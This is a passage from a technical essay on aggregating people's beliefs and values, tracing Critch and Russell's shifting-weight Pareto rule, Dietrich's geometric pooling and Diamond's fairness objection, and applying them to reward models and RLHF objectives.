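In *Servant of Many Masters*, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell consider a machine that acts for several people, whom they call principals. Before the machine observes anything, the principals choose its policy, a plan that specifies an action for every series of observations it might make. The principals want a policy that is Pareto optimal ex ante, meaning that no other policy is better for one of them without being worse for another, when each judges by their own beliefs and values.

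If the machine can also choose among plans at random, every such plan maximises some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities. Suppose the machine makes one observation $o$ and then takes the action $a(o)$. Grouping the terms by observation gives

$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}_i[u_i] = \sum_o \Big[ \sum_i w_i\, p_i(o)\; \mathbb{E}_i\big[u_i \mid o, a(o)\big] \Big].$$

The action chosen after one observation doesn't affect the terms for any other, so the machine should maximise the bracket for whatever it observes. Principal $i$'s weight in that bracket is $w_i\,p_i(o)$. After $t$ observations it is

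$$w_i \times p_i\big(o_1, \dots, o_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}\big),$$

the starting weight multiplied by the probability that principal $i$ gave to everything the machine has seen, given its own actions. If the principals share their beliefs, these probabilities are equal, the relative weights never change, and we are back with Harsanyi's formula.

Mongin's state-dependent aggregate already contained these weights, since it counts each annotator's values in proportion to the probability they gave to the state. Algebraically, the formula is Bayes' rule applied to a hidden coin toss. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) describes the machine as acting as if the toss had settled both whose beliefs describe the world and whose values are correct, and as if its observations were evidence about the outcome. Critch calls the coin a fiction. The machine treats traffic records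 as evidence about whose taste in towns is right, although they can't show this.

### A bet over a cake

Critch and Russell illustrate the rule with Alice and Bob, whose robot will soon divide a cake between them. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake is red and 10 per cent sure it is green, and Bob's probabilities are the reverse. Neither cares about the colour. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30.

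If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. Both prefer this plan, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

The weight formula produces the bet. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3.

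Suppose the robot keeps a fixed weight $r$ on Alice and $1-r$ on Bob. Once it has seen the cake, giving Alice all of it scores $30r$, splitting it scores 20, and giving Bob all of it scores $30(1-r)$, whatever the colour. The robot therefore gives Alice everything if $r$ is above two-thirds, gives Bob everything if $r$ is below one-third, and splits the cake if $r$ is in between. At exactly two-thirds, splitting ties with giving Alice everything, and the robot could use the colour to break the tie. But Bob then gets at most half the cake, so he can't expect more than 20. Likewise, at exactly one-third, Alice can't expect more than 20. No fixed weight lets both of them expect 27.

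The bet has the same structure as the bypass. Whichever colour the cake is, the bet yields a total utility of 30 and splitting yields 40, so with equal weights splitting is better by statewise dominance. Alice and Bob agree on the bet only because their forecasts conflict.

### How quickly the weights move

Small differences between forecasts compound into large differences in weight. Suppose one annotator thinks 60 per cent of runners with a certain injury recover within a month and another thinks 50 per cent. If they start with equal weights and 180 of the next 300 runners recover, the first annotator's weight is then about 420 times the second's ($1.2^{180} \times 0.8^{120}$). An annotator who gave zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all influence.

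Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple version of such a machine. It moves around a grid towards one of two goals. Principal 1 wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that its moves always succeed, while principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move fails with probability 0.2. In a world where moves always succeed, the machine set off towards goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. Each success had multiplied principal 1's relative weight by 1.25, for a total increase of about sixfold. In a world where moves can fail, the first move failed, and principal 1's weight fell to zero.

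Economists have found a similar pattern in markets. According to *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006), people's discount factors and beliefs entirely determine who survives in any Pareto-optimal allocation. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* traces this result to a likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities two people's models gave to the observed history. The weights in Critch and Russell's formula depend on the same ratio.

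The LessWrong post *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* questions whether each principal would choose these bets individually. The weights change as if every principal staked all their influence at each observation, dividing it among the possible results in proportion to the probabilities they assigned, and the pot was then split in proportion to the stakes on the actual result. A self-interested principal would often bet differently, because some shifts in weight matter a great deal to them and others don't matter at all. In the cake example, once the robot knows the colour, raising Alice's share of the weight from 0.40 to 0.60 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.65 to 0.70 wins her the whole cake. The formula still makes sense for the group because it keeps the overall plan Pareto optimal.

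### One group with one belief

In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) asks whether a group can behave like a single rational agent that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. His example adapts a story from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler about two gentlemen deciding whether to fight a duel. There are three possible states: gentleman 1 is stronger and would win, gentleman 2 is stronger and would win, or they are equally strong but gentleman 2 would win because he has a better weapon. Both gentlemen value not fighting at 0 and winning at 1, but gentleman 1 values losing at −5 and gentleman 2 values it at 0.

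Averaging their values gives the group a utility of 0.5 if gentleman 1 wins and −2 if gentleman 2 wins. The two men then learn that gentleman 2 has no better weapon.

| Belief | 1 is stronger | 2 is stronger | 2 has a better weapon | Expected utility of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the news** | | | | |
| Gentleman 1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gentleman 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
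| Group, averaged belief | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.75 |
| Group, geometric belief | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.74 |
| **After the news** | | | | |
| Gentleman 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Gentleman 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Group, average of the new beliefs | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Group, old average updated by Bayes' rule | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Group, geometric belief | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.01 |

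Both men want to fight throughout. A group that averages their beliefs refuses at first, but it judges that it should fight if it learns that there is no better weapon, because the duel would then be worth 0.08. When it learns this and averages the two men's new beliefs, it refuses again, so it can't carry out its own plan. Dietrich points out that someone could exploit such a group with a series of bets that guarantees it a loss.

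The mismatch arises because gentleman 1 had given the news a probability of 0.9 and gentleman 2 only 0.3. Applying Bayes' rule to the old average is therefore the same as averaging the new beliefs with weights in the ratio 3 to 1, which gives $0.75 \times 0.94 + 0.25 \times 0.50 = 0.83$. The probabilities that set this ratio are Critch and Russell's factor $p_i(o)$ again, but here the factor affects only beliefs.

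A group that averages once and then updates the result by Bayes' rule is therefore consistent. It becomes inconsistent only if it goes back to its members and pools again. Dietrich's rules have to use members' current preferences, without a record of their earlier beliefs. He notes that letting the weights depend on those preferences doesn't make averaging consistent, unless one person alone determines the group's beliefs.

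*Geometric pooling* avoids the mismatch by giving the same answer whether people update before pooling or the group updates afterwards. It raises each person's probability for a state to the power of that person's weight, multiplies the results across people, and rescales the products to sum to 1. When person $i$ learns that event $E$ has happened, they divide their probability for every state in $E$ by the same number, $p_i(E)$. Pooling combines these divisors into one factor common to every state in $E$, and rescaling cancels it.

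### Dietrich's axioms and the case of two states

Dietrich proves that, given three axioms, no other way of pooling beliefs works. *Dynamic Rationality* requires that when everyone learns an event, the group's new preferences are its old preferences conditional on that event. *Minimal Pareto* requires the group to be indifferent between two acts if everyone is, but only when all members hold identical beliefs about everything. *Continuity* requires that small changes in people's preferences never make the group's preferences jump. He also assumes that the group maximises expected utility and that there is always some state that everyone considers possible. If people's values stay fixed, the axioms hold exactly when

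$$p_0(s) \propto \prod_i p_i(s)^{v_i} \;\text{ with }\; v_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i v_i = 1, \qquad u_0 = \sum_i a_i u_i,$$

up to a constant in $u_0$. If values can vary too, the weights may depend on values but never on beliefs, provided that each person has some pair of lotteries that only they care about.

Dietrich's Minimal Pareto is weaker than the restricted condition that leads to linear pooling, because people can agree on a probability while holding conflicting beliefs. Suppose everyone agrees that leaving the European Union will probably harm Britain's economy. Some think the government's advisers said it would and were telling the truth, while others think the advisers said it wouldn't and were mistaken. The restricted condition still counts preferences based on this shared probability. Dietrich conjectures that any continuous rule satisfying both the restricted condition and Dynamic Rationality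 must take the group's beliefs from one person.

The theorem fails when there are exactly two states, because the axioms then also permit averaging. With two states, learning an event reveals either the true state or nothing, so updating hardly constrains how the group pools.

The runner's injury has two states, but the exception helps little because real evidence seldom settles a question. Suppose Anna and Dev, who give a strain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, see a scan result that both consider three times as likely with a fracture. Anna's probability of a strain falls to 0.75 and Dev's to 0.25, which average 0.5. Updating their old average of 0.7 by Bayes' rule instead gives 0.44. Geometric pooling with equal weights gives 0.75 before the scan, and updating that by Bayes' rule gives 0.5, the same as pooling their updated probabilities. In Dietrich's framework we would model the scan by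 listing every combination of injury and result, which makes four states, so the theorem applies again.

### What geometric pooling costs

Averaging has its own advantage over geometric pooling, because its result doesn't depend on how finely we describe the states. The bypass annotators give growth probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and equal-weight geometric pooling gives 0.5. Suppose we divide growth into growth at the centre and growth on the outskirts. If annotator 1 gives these 0.81 and 0.09, and annotator 2 gives them 0.01 and 0.09, the pooled probability of growth drops to 0.375, although neither annotator has changed their mind about growth. Geometric pooling therefore adds another source of the preference reversals that Hild, Jeffrey and Risse describe in *Flipping and ex post aggregation* (2003).

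Dietrich replies that averaging isn't stable in practice either, because people who start to consider new possibilities tend to revise their old probabilities. Even if that's true, a developer who uses geometric pooling still has to justify a particular list of states.

Geometric pooling also does little to combine private evidence. For the two annotators whose independent clues each led to a probability of 0.8, it gives 0.8 instead of 0.94, just as averaging does. Weights of 1 each, instead of one-half, would give the right answer in this case, but they would also move the group's probability away from one that everyone shares, which violates Minimal Pareto. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart identify conditions under which geometric pooling matches the conclusion of an ideal Bayesian observer, which they describe as restrictive.

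### Settling bets or building one agent

Critch and Russell's machine and Dietrich's group can both carry out their plans. The machine's values appear to change as it learns, because the degree to which it serves each person changes, whereas the group changes only its beliefs.

Dietrich's group and Critch and Russell's machine also treat unanimous preferences differently. With equal weights on values, Dietrich's group would split the cake, although Alice and Bob would each expect 7 more units of utility from the bet. It would also refuse the duel that both gentlemen want until it learned about the weapon, whereas Critch and Russell's machine would let them fight from the start.

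When annotators rate advice that other people will follow, it seems easier to defend letting a record of good forecasts affect only the weight given to an annotator's beliefs, not the weight given to their values. If annotator 1 correctly predicts what the bypass will do, the council has reason to consult annotator 1 about the next road, but no obvious reason to care less about the residents who want quiet.

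Pivato (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, restricts the Pareto principle to preferences that remain stable in the long run as people update on new information. This *eventual Pareto* principle makes the social planner a utilitarian but, apart from a weak compatibility condition, doesn't tie the planner's beliefs to anyone else's. If the effect of a bypass eventually becomes clear, one of the two annotators will stop wanting it, so the principle doesn't cover their agreement.

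### Would people stand by the bargain?

Alice and Bob both accept the bet before they see the cake. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob would rather have half of it. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the arrangement works only if the principals remain willing to uphold it after their implicit bets are settled.

In the grid experiment, Desai and colleagues tracked the reward that the losing principal could still expect. When moves always succeeded, principal 2's estimate stayed high until the machine turned, then fell sharply. In the other world, principal 1 knew after one move that the machine would never reach goal 1. Desai and colleagues note that people in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. A conference reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* doubted that people would accept such a deal at all, since they often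 prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else.

Critch told Filan (2020) in an interview that he doesn't treat the theorem as a recommendation. He studies ex ante Pareto optimality because a more attractive plan makes people more likely to cooperate instead of building rival systems. But he thinks the resulting plan can be unfair, because it penalises people for mistaken beliefs that may be the only reason they joined. Filan pointed out that stock markets also reward better forecasts and seem stable. Critch replied that people have revolted against them too, citing Occupy Wall Street. He would like the parties to share information before they commit.

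The theorem assumes that each principal knows what the others believe and still disagrees. Annotators usually work alone, and their beliefs may differ only because one of them has read something the others haven't. Shifting weight between them would then penalise some annotators for not knowing something they could have learned in a short conversation.

People can also gain by misreporting their beliefs, although a different reviewer thought the rule would discourage this because a principal gains influence by supplying a model that predicts well. Suppose that in the cake example Alice claims to think red and green equally likely. She still gets the whole cake when it is red. When it is green, her weight and Bob's are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.9, so splitting the cake scores 28 and giving Bob everything scores 27. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects $0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 20 = 29$, instead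 of the 27 she would expect if she reported honestly. Bob expects only 18, less than if they had agreed to share the cake.

### A reward model frozen after training

Developers usually stop updating a reward model once they have trained it, and we can derive what this does from Critch and Russell's fixed-weight rule. Suppose that a response-level reward is a weighted sum of annotators' expected utilities, which ordinary training achieves only under special conditions. Facts reach the model through the prompt, and annotators take them into account when they label responses to it. The reward is then

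$$r(x,y) = \sum_i a_i\, \mathbb{E}_i\big[u_i \mid x, y\big],$$

with the same weights $a_i$ for every prompt $x$. For ex ante Pareto optimality across prompts, each $a_i$ would have to be multiplied by the probability that annotator $i$ had given to the facts in $x$. Training data don't contain that probability, because annotators compare responses to one prompt at a time and nobody asks how likely they thought its contents were. The reward model is therefore in the position of the robot with a fixed $r$. It can respect unanimous preferences within each prompt and still produce a policy that every annotator considers worse overall than some other policy.

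To see the difference, suppose the council can ask the chatbot for advice either before its study or afterwards, with the result in the prompt. With equal starting weights, the bypass and the repair score as follows.

| Aggregate | Before the study | After it predicts growth | After it predicts quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights shift with forecasts | bypass, 0.9 to 0.6 | bypass, 0.9 to 0.6 | bypass, 0.9 to 0.6 |
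| One pooled belief, fixed weights on values | repair, 0.6 to 0.5 | repair, 0.6 to 0.5 | repair, 0.6 to 0.5 |
| Frozen response-level reward | bypass, 0.9 to 0.6 | repair, 0.6 to 0.5 | repair, 0.6 to 0.5 |

The recommendation changes only under the frozen reward, and it changes whatever the study finds. A council that followed the chatbot would therefore go through the planned reversal described earlier.

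Facts that never appear in the prompt have no effect on a frozen reward. Suppose researchers discover after training that only 30 per cent of injuries like the runner's are strains. With equal weights on Anna and Dev, light training would still score 0.70 and rest 0.50, and the developer would have to collect new labels to change these scores. With an outcome-level reward, the developer could keep the annotators' average value of 0.5 for missing the race and change only the probability model. Light training would then score 0.3, and the chatbot would recommend rest.

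## Diamond's objection and the conflict that remains when beliefs are shared

If annotators shared the same beliefs, the conflicts over the bypass and the cake would disappear. A weighted sum of utilities would then satisfy both ex ante and ex post Pareto. But an equally weighted sum depends only on total utility, however unequally people share it. In 1967, Peter Diamond objected that Harsanyi's formula leaves out a kind of fairness.

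### A kidney and a coin flip

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, use this case to explain the common judgment that the hospital should hold a lottery. Let receiving the kidney have utility 1 and not receiving it have utility 0, and write the two patients' utilities as a pair.

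| | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to patient 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 |
| Toss a coin for it | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Total utility is 1 in every case, so an equally weighted sum ranks the two options equally. Diamond thinks the coin toss is better because it gives patient 2 a "fair shake".

His objection applies to more than sums. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, identify the axiom at stake as *independence*, when applied to society's preferences. It implies that if society is indifferent between $p$ and $q$, it stays indifferent when we mix each of them with the same third option $r$ in the same proportion:

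$$p \sim q \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \,\sim\, \alpha q + (1-\alpha) r.$$

Let $p$ give the kidney to patient 1 and $q$ give it to patient 2, and set $r = p$ and $\alpha = \tfrac12$. The left-hand side then gives the kidney to patient 1 outright, and the right-hand side is the coin toss. Anyone who accepts independence and thinks it equally good to save either patient must therefore be indifferent between the two.

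Diamond has to reject statewise dominance as well as independence. Mongin and Pivato point out that statewise dominance leads to the same indifference, because the toss produces an equally good outcome whichever way the coin lands. Diamond can keep ex ante Pareto, which doesn't apply here because patient 1 would rather have the kidney outright.

Courts have shared this intuition. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat, and the judge at his trial held that the victims should have been chosen by lot. Epstein and Segal note that the judge also argued that a lottery guards against partiality. A utilitarian can accept this second argument, because less corruption is a better result. But Diamond claims that the coin toss is fairer even when the hospital can be trusted to be impartial.

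### Harsanyi's replies

Harsanyi answered in 1975 that society should meet the same standards of rationality as individuals. Amartya Sen replied that this begs the question, because the example is meant to test whether those standards are right for society.

Harsanyi's better reply is that people already get their health and talents by chance, from what he called "the great biological lottery produced by nature". He asked why a bureaucrat's lottery would be any fairer. If artificial lotteries added fairness, we would have a reason to reshuffle genes at random among people, which few would consider an improvement.

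Epstein and Segal agree about the genes. Their axiom favours a lottery only between options that society ranks equally, and if everyone has already had a chance through natural luck, society may no longer be indifferent about who gets what. But their theory has no rule for when the relevant history begins. In the kidney case, someone still has to decide whether falling ill already counted as a fair lottery.

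A related objection is that Diamond's reasoning would require the hospital to keep tossing the coin forever. Once the coin lands heads, patient 1 is certain to receive the kidney, so another toss looks fairer, just as the first did. Epstein and Segal reply that patient 2 has had a fair chance and no longer has an equal claim. To reflect this in society's preferences, they change the formula after the toss.

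In their example, two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, and 0, 1 or 2 units of money are worth 0, 2 or 3. Society maximises the product of expected utilities, so it prefers equal expectations. The best plan tosses a coin for health and gives each person one unit of money. But once person 1 wins, the plan scores $12 \times 2 = 24$, while giving both units of money to the loser scores $10 \times 3 = 30$, so society would break its promise. It keeps the promise if it instead maximises

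$$u_1 u_2 + 12\,u_1 + 2\,u_2,$$

which gives the plan 172 and the alternative 156. The added terms reflect the utilities, 2 and 12, that the two people would have had if the coin had landed the other way. The plan is now consistent, but society's ranking depends on something that never happened.

### A conflict without disagreement

Suppose the hospital could instead give both patients a treatment worth 0.45 for certain. Each expects 0.5 from tossing a coin for the kidney, so both prefer the toss, and ex ante Pareto requires society to prefer it too. But a rule that ranks outcomes by the worst-off person gives the toss 0 and the treatment 0.45 whichever way the coin lands, so statewise dominance requires society to prefer the treatment. The two requirements conflict even though the patients share correct beliefs about the odds and both prefer the toss.

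An equally weighted sum avoids the conflict, since the toss yields a total of 1 in each state and the treatment yields 0.9. The conflict comes from caring about equality, and a mild concern is enough to produce it. Define the *equally distributed equivalent* of a distribution as the utility level that would be just as good if everyone had it. For (1, 0), the worst-off rule makes this 0 and the average makes it 0.5. A more moderate rule averages the square roots of the utilities and squares the result, which gives

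$$\Big(\tfrac12\sqrt{1} + \tfrac12\sqrt{0}\Big)^2 = 0.25.$$

Under this rule, any treatment worth between 0.25 and 0.5 to each patient causes the same conflict. The range shrinks as the concern for equality weakens, but it disappears only when the equivalent equals the average.

We could instead apply the concern for equality to people's expectations. This is *ex ante egalitarianism*, whereas *ex post egalitarianism* judges the distribution in each state and then averages over states. In an example by Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico that Mongin and Pivato discuss, one option gives A a utility of 3 and B a utility of 1 for certain. The other uses a fair coin to decide which of them gets 4 and which gets 0. Both people expect 2 from the coin, so an ex ante egalitarian prefers it, even though it is certain to distribute the same total more unequally.

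Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, illustrates how strange this can be. Suppose climate change will harm either the low latitudes or the high ones, and will make the distribution of well-being much worse either way. If each person might gain or lose and nobody's expected utility falls, an ex ante egalitarian considers the change harmless, while also considering every possible outcome a catastrophe.

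Each of the obvious rules therefore gives something up:

| Rule | Ex ante Pareto | Statewise dominance | Aversion to unequal utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected utilities | yes | yes | no |
| Lowest expected utility | yes | no | yes |
| Expected utility of whoever is worst off | no | yes | yes |

No impartial rule can have all three properties, because the toss and a suitable treatment would always produce a contradiction. Zuber reaches a similar conclusion without assuming impartiality. His theorem, which already ruled out differing beliefs, also leaves society with a weighted sum of utilities, and so with no aversion to inequality of *utilities*. A sum of utilities still favoured sharing well-being equally in the earlier example where utility was the square root of well-being, and someone satisfied with that degree of concern for the worse off faces no trilemma.

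### Which condition to give up

Adler and Sanchirico give up ex ante Pareto. They want policymakers to care about "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects". In practice, this tends to mean spending more to prevent disasters such as pandemics and terrorist attacks, in which everyone runs a small risk but a few people suffer terribly.

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, treats the problem as one of when society chooses. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two people can make better use of a divisible resource. All of it is worth 2 to the favoured person and 1 to the other. An egalitarian who waits for the toss gives the favoured person one-third of the resource and the other person two-thirds, so each gets a utility of 2/3. An egalitarian who plans before the toss promises everything to whoever is favoured,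 so each has an expected utility of 1. A utilitarian gives everything to the favoured person whether the choice is made before or after the toss.

Myerson proves that a Pareto-optimal rule must be utilitarian if it satisfies linearity, which roughly means that it makes no difference when society plans. He then weakens linearity to concavity, under which nobody expects to lose if society plans early, and adds that removing unchosen options must not change the choice. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules meet these conditions. Egalitarian rules can therefore satisfy reasonable conditions on timing, although timing can still affect what they choose.

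John Broome tries to keep expected utility by describing the outcomes more fully, so that losing the kidney after a fair draw is a different outcome from never having had a chance. If being passed over without a draw lowers patient 2's utility by a further 0.1, total utility is 1 with the toss and 0.9 if the kidney is given outright, so even a utilitarian prefers the toss. Broome would treat unequal distributions similarly, by including concern about inequality in individual utilities.

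Bradley and Stefánsson accept that outcomes need careful description but doubt that this is enough, since someone must still say how to redescribe them without contradiction. Fleurbaey adds that some simple ways of building inequality into utility turn the theory back into ex post egalitarianism. Redescribing outcomes whenever a verdict looks wrong would also leave the conditions with nothing to rule out.

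Fleurbaey's own proposal limits violations of ex ante Pareto. A common ex post rule adds up a concave function of people's utilities, such as the square root, and takes the expected value. This rule can override a preference everyone shares, even when no inequality is possible. Suppose a fair coin flip gives both patients a utility of 1 or both 0, while the alternative gives both 0.3. Both patients prefer the coin flip because its expected utility is 0.5. But the expected square root of each patient's utility is 0.5 for the coin flip and about 0.55 for the alternative, so the rule chooses the alternative.

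Fleurbaey therefore takes the expected value of the equally distributed equivalent. When everyone shares the same fate, this equals each person's expected utility, so the rule follows their preference for the coin. For the kidney, the square-root version gives the toss 0.25 and the certain treatment 0.45. It overrides the patients' preference for the toss only because the toss would leave them unequal. He proves that essentially only rules of this kind satisfy dominance and respect unanimity both when there is no risk and when everyone bears the same risk.

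He defends overriding the patients by distinguishing informed from uninformed preferences. Both patients like the toss only because they don't know who will win. The observer doesn't know either, but knows that one patient will end up with 1 and the other with 0, which is all an impartial observer needs to know. If the patients knew how the coin would land, one of them would prefer the treatment.

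Awkwardly, the rule can reject a risk that affects only the person who wants to take it. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a utility of 2, and Ann can take a gamble that would give her 4.2 or 0 with equal chances. She expects 2.1 and wants to take it, and Bob is unaffected. The square-root version scores the gamble at about 1.75 and the status quo at 2, so it ranks the gamble lower. Whether it favors Ann's gamble can also depend on how well off Bob is, even if he died long ago. Fleurbaey shows that if society must also respect the preferences of a subgroup that shares a risk while everyone else faces none, dominance leads back to a weighted sum of utilities.

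Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise in 1997. As Mongin and Pivato explain, the rule uses several sets of weights, each with a weight for every person in every state. It scores an option by its lowest weighted average across the sets. One example has four sets. The first gives person 1 a weight of 0.3 if the coin lands heads and 0.4 if it lands tails, and gives person 2 weights of 0.2 and 0.1. The other three swap the two people, the two sides of the coin, or both.

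The compromise scores tossing for the kidney at 0.4 and giving it to patient 1 outright at 0.3, so it prefers the toss, as Diamond would want. It scores a certain 0.5 for each patient at 0.5, above the toss, as an ex post egalitarian would want. But it violates both conditions. It ranks a certain 0.45 for each patient above the toss, although both patients prefer the toss. It also ranks the toss above a certain 0.35 for each patient, although it ranks each possible result of the toss below that certain 0.35. Fleurbaey criticises such mixed rules for combining the drawbacks of the two views. Mongin and Pivato add that it isn't clear how to choose the weights or what they mean.

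### What one scalar reward can express

A policy that samples its responses is also a lottery, so training a chatbot raises the same choice. Suppose two groups of annotators rate three responses to a prompt. Response $y_1$ is worth 1 to group 1 and 0 to group 2, $y_2$ is worth the reverse, and $y_3$ is worth 0.45 to both. If each response has a single score $r(y)$, a policy's expected reward is linear in its probabilities, so no mixture can beat the best single response. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ tie for the top score, a policy that chooses between them at random earns the same expected reward as one that always gives $y_1$, which is the indifference Diamond objected to.

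The penalty for drifting from the base model does produce mixtures, but their proportions come from the base model's training, not from any attempt to give the groups equal chances. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ have equal scores and the base model gives $y_1$ nine times as often as $y_2$, the trained policy does too.

To favour one kind of equality or the other, a developer could give each group $g$ its own reward $r_g$ and choose between two objectives:

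$$\max_\pi\, \min_g \sum_y \pi(y)\, r_g(y) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\pi \sum_y \pi(y)\, \min_g r_g(y).$$

The objective on the left, used in MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the lowest expected reward across groups. It mixes $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally, which gives each group an expected reward of 0.5. The objective on the right maximises the expected value of the lowest reward, and it always gives $y_3$. It needs no special training method, because $\min_g r_g(y)$ is a single score for each response.

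Even the objective on the right is only partly ex post if the rewards are response-level. A response that advises the user to toss a coin between the two courses of action has an expected utility of 0.5 for each group, so it beats $y_3$, but a policy that tosses the coin itself, by sampling $y_1$ or $y_2$, scores 0. To treat the two coins alike, a developer would need to use an outcome-level reward and take the worst-off group's utility in each state before averaging.

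No single score can reproduce the ranking of policies on the left. Always giving $y_1$ and always giving $y_2$ each leave one group with 0, so they would need equal scores. Every mixture of them would then have the same expected score, but the equal mixture should rank higher because it gives both groups 0.5.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version for tasks with many steps. A *Markovian* reward depends only on the current state of the environment and the action taken. They consider rules that rank policies by their expected returns under several rewards, and show that a single Markovian reward can reproduce such a ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does. It therefore cannot reproduce a ranking by lowest expected return unless one of the original rewards gives the lowest return under every policy. The theorem also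 excludes rules that give one reward absolute priority over another. Skalse and Abate describe it as an analogue of Harsanyi's theorem.

Their theorem concerns the ranking of all policies, because training seldom finds the best one. They note that a scalar reward can make any fixed, deterministic policy optimal. With the drift penalty, a developer could also make a chosen mixture $\pi$ the unique optimum by setting $r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\big)$, provided that $\pi$ gives every response some probability. But the developer would first have to find the fair mixture by some other means.

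The objective on the left requires comparing levels of reward between groups, whereas a sum requires comparing only gains and losses. Bradley–Terry training leaves the level undetermined, so adding 1 to all of group 1's scores would fit that group's labels equally well. In this example, group 2 would then score no higher than group 1 under any policy, so the objective would always choose $y_2$. The comparisons don't determine a zero point for each group, so a developer must choose one.

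The developer must also decide whether to find the worst-off group for each prompt or after averaging over prompts. Myerson's example applies directly. If group 1 has twice as much at stake as group 2 on one prompt, and group 2 has twice as much at stake as group 1 on another, equalising prompt by prompt gives each group 2/3. Equalising the averages gives each group 1, because each gets its preferred response on the prompt where it has more at stake. If many users ask the same question, sampling responses is more like taking turns than a single coin toss, which may make unequal results on any one occasion easier to accept.

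Neither difficulty involves disagreement about facts, and the objective does not help resolve such disagreement. If each annotator's reward is an expected utility under their own beliefs, maximising the lowest expected reward selects the bypass, because both annotators expect more utility from it than from the repair.

### Why Nash learning also randomises

Nash learning from human feedback can also produce a mixture, but it doesn't aim at equal chances. Halpern and colleagues explain that it skips the scalar reward and treats training as a game between two policies. Let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The method looks for

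$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Mixing responses helps when majorities form a cycle, as when two-thirds of annotators prefer $a$ to $b$, two-thirds prefer $b$ to $c$, and two-thirds prefer $c$ to $a$. A policy that always gives $a$ loses to $c$ two-thirds of the time. A policy that gives each response a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent, as in rock, paper, scissors. Social choice theorists call this policy a *maximal lottery*. If one response beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always gives that response.

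Nash learning does not by itself protect a minority. If group 1 makes up 51 per cent of annotators, $y_1$ beats both $y_2$ and $y_3$, and Nash learning always gives $y_1$. If the groups are exactly equal in size, all three responses tie and every policy is a solution, including one that never serves group 2. Maximising the lowest expected reward would mix $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally in both cases.

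## Telling annotators' beliefs apart from their values

A developer who wants to score outcomes instead of responses needs to distinguish what annotators value from what they expect to happen. Preference data record only which response an annotator chose, and different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same choices.

The bypass annotators agree for opposite reasons, and both value the bypass at 0.9 and the repair at 0.6. Two other annotators who both want growth and both give it a probability of 0.9 would have the same expected utilities, so they would produce the same labels. The second pair's agreement is genuine, and an aggregate can follow it without violating statewise dominance. A developer who sees only the labels therefore can't tell whether ex ante and ex post Pareto conflict.

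### What one annotator's choices reveal

More comparisons could help separate an annotator's beliefs from her values if she values each outcome the same way in every state. Suppose Anna compares light training with a lottery that lets the runner race with a stated probability and otherwise breaks the bone. She prefers training until that probability reaches 0.9, so her probability of a strain is 0.9. Comparing rest with the same lottery then shows how she values missing the race. This method works only in principle, because chatbots don't offer such lotteries.

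Her values may vary with the state, though. Missing the race might seem worse if the injury turns out to be only a strain, because the runner then missed it for nothing. Once we allow this, choices no longer determine beliefs. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, traces the problem to a rescaling, the same one that Duffie used against regulators: different probabilities lead to the same choices if the utilities in each state change in inverse proportion. The rescaling gives Anna a double who shares Dev's forecast:

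| | Anna | Her double |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a strain | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Value of racing, if a strain | 1 | 1.8 |
| Value of missing the race, if a strain | 0.7 | 1.26 |
| Value of missing the race, if a fracture | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Value of breaking the bone, if a fracture | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility of light training | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected utility of rest | 0.7 | 0.7 |

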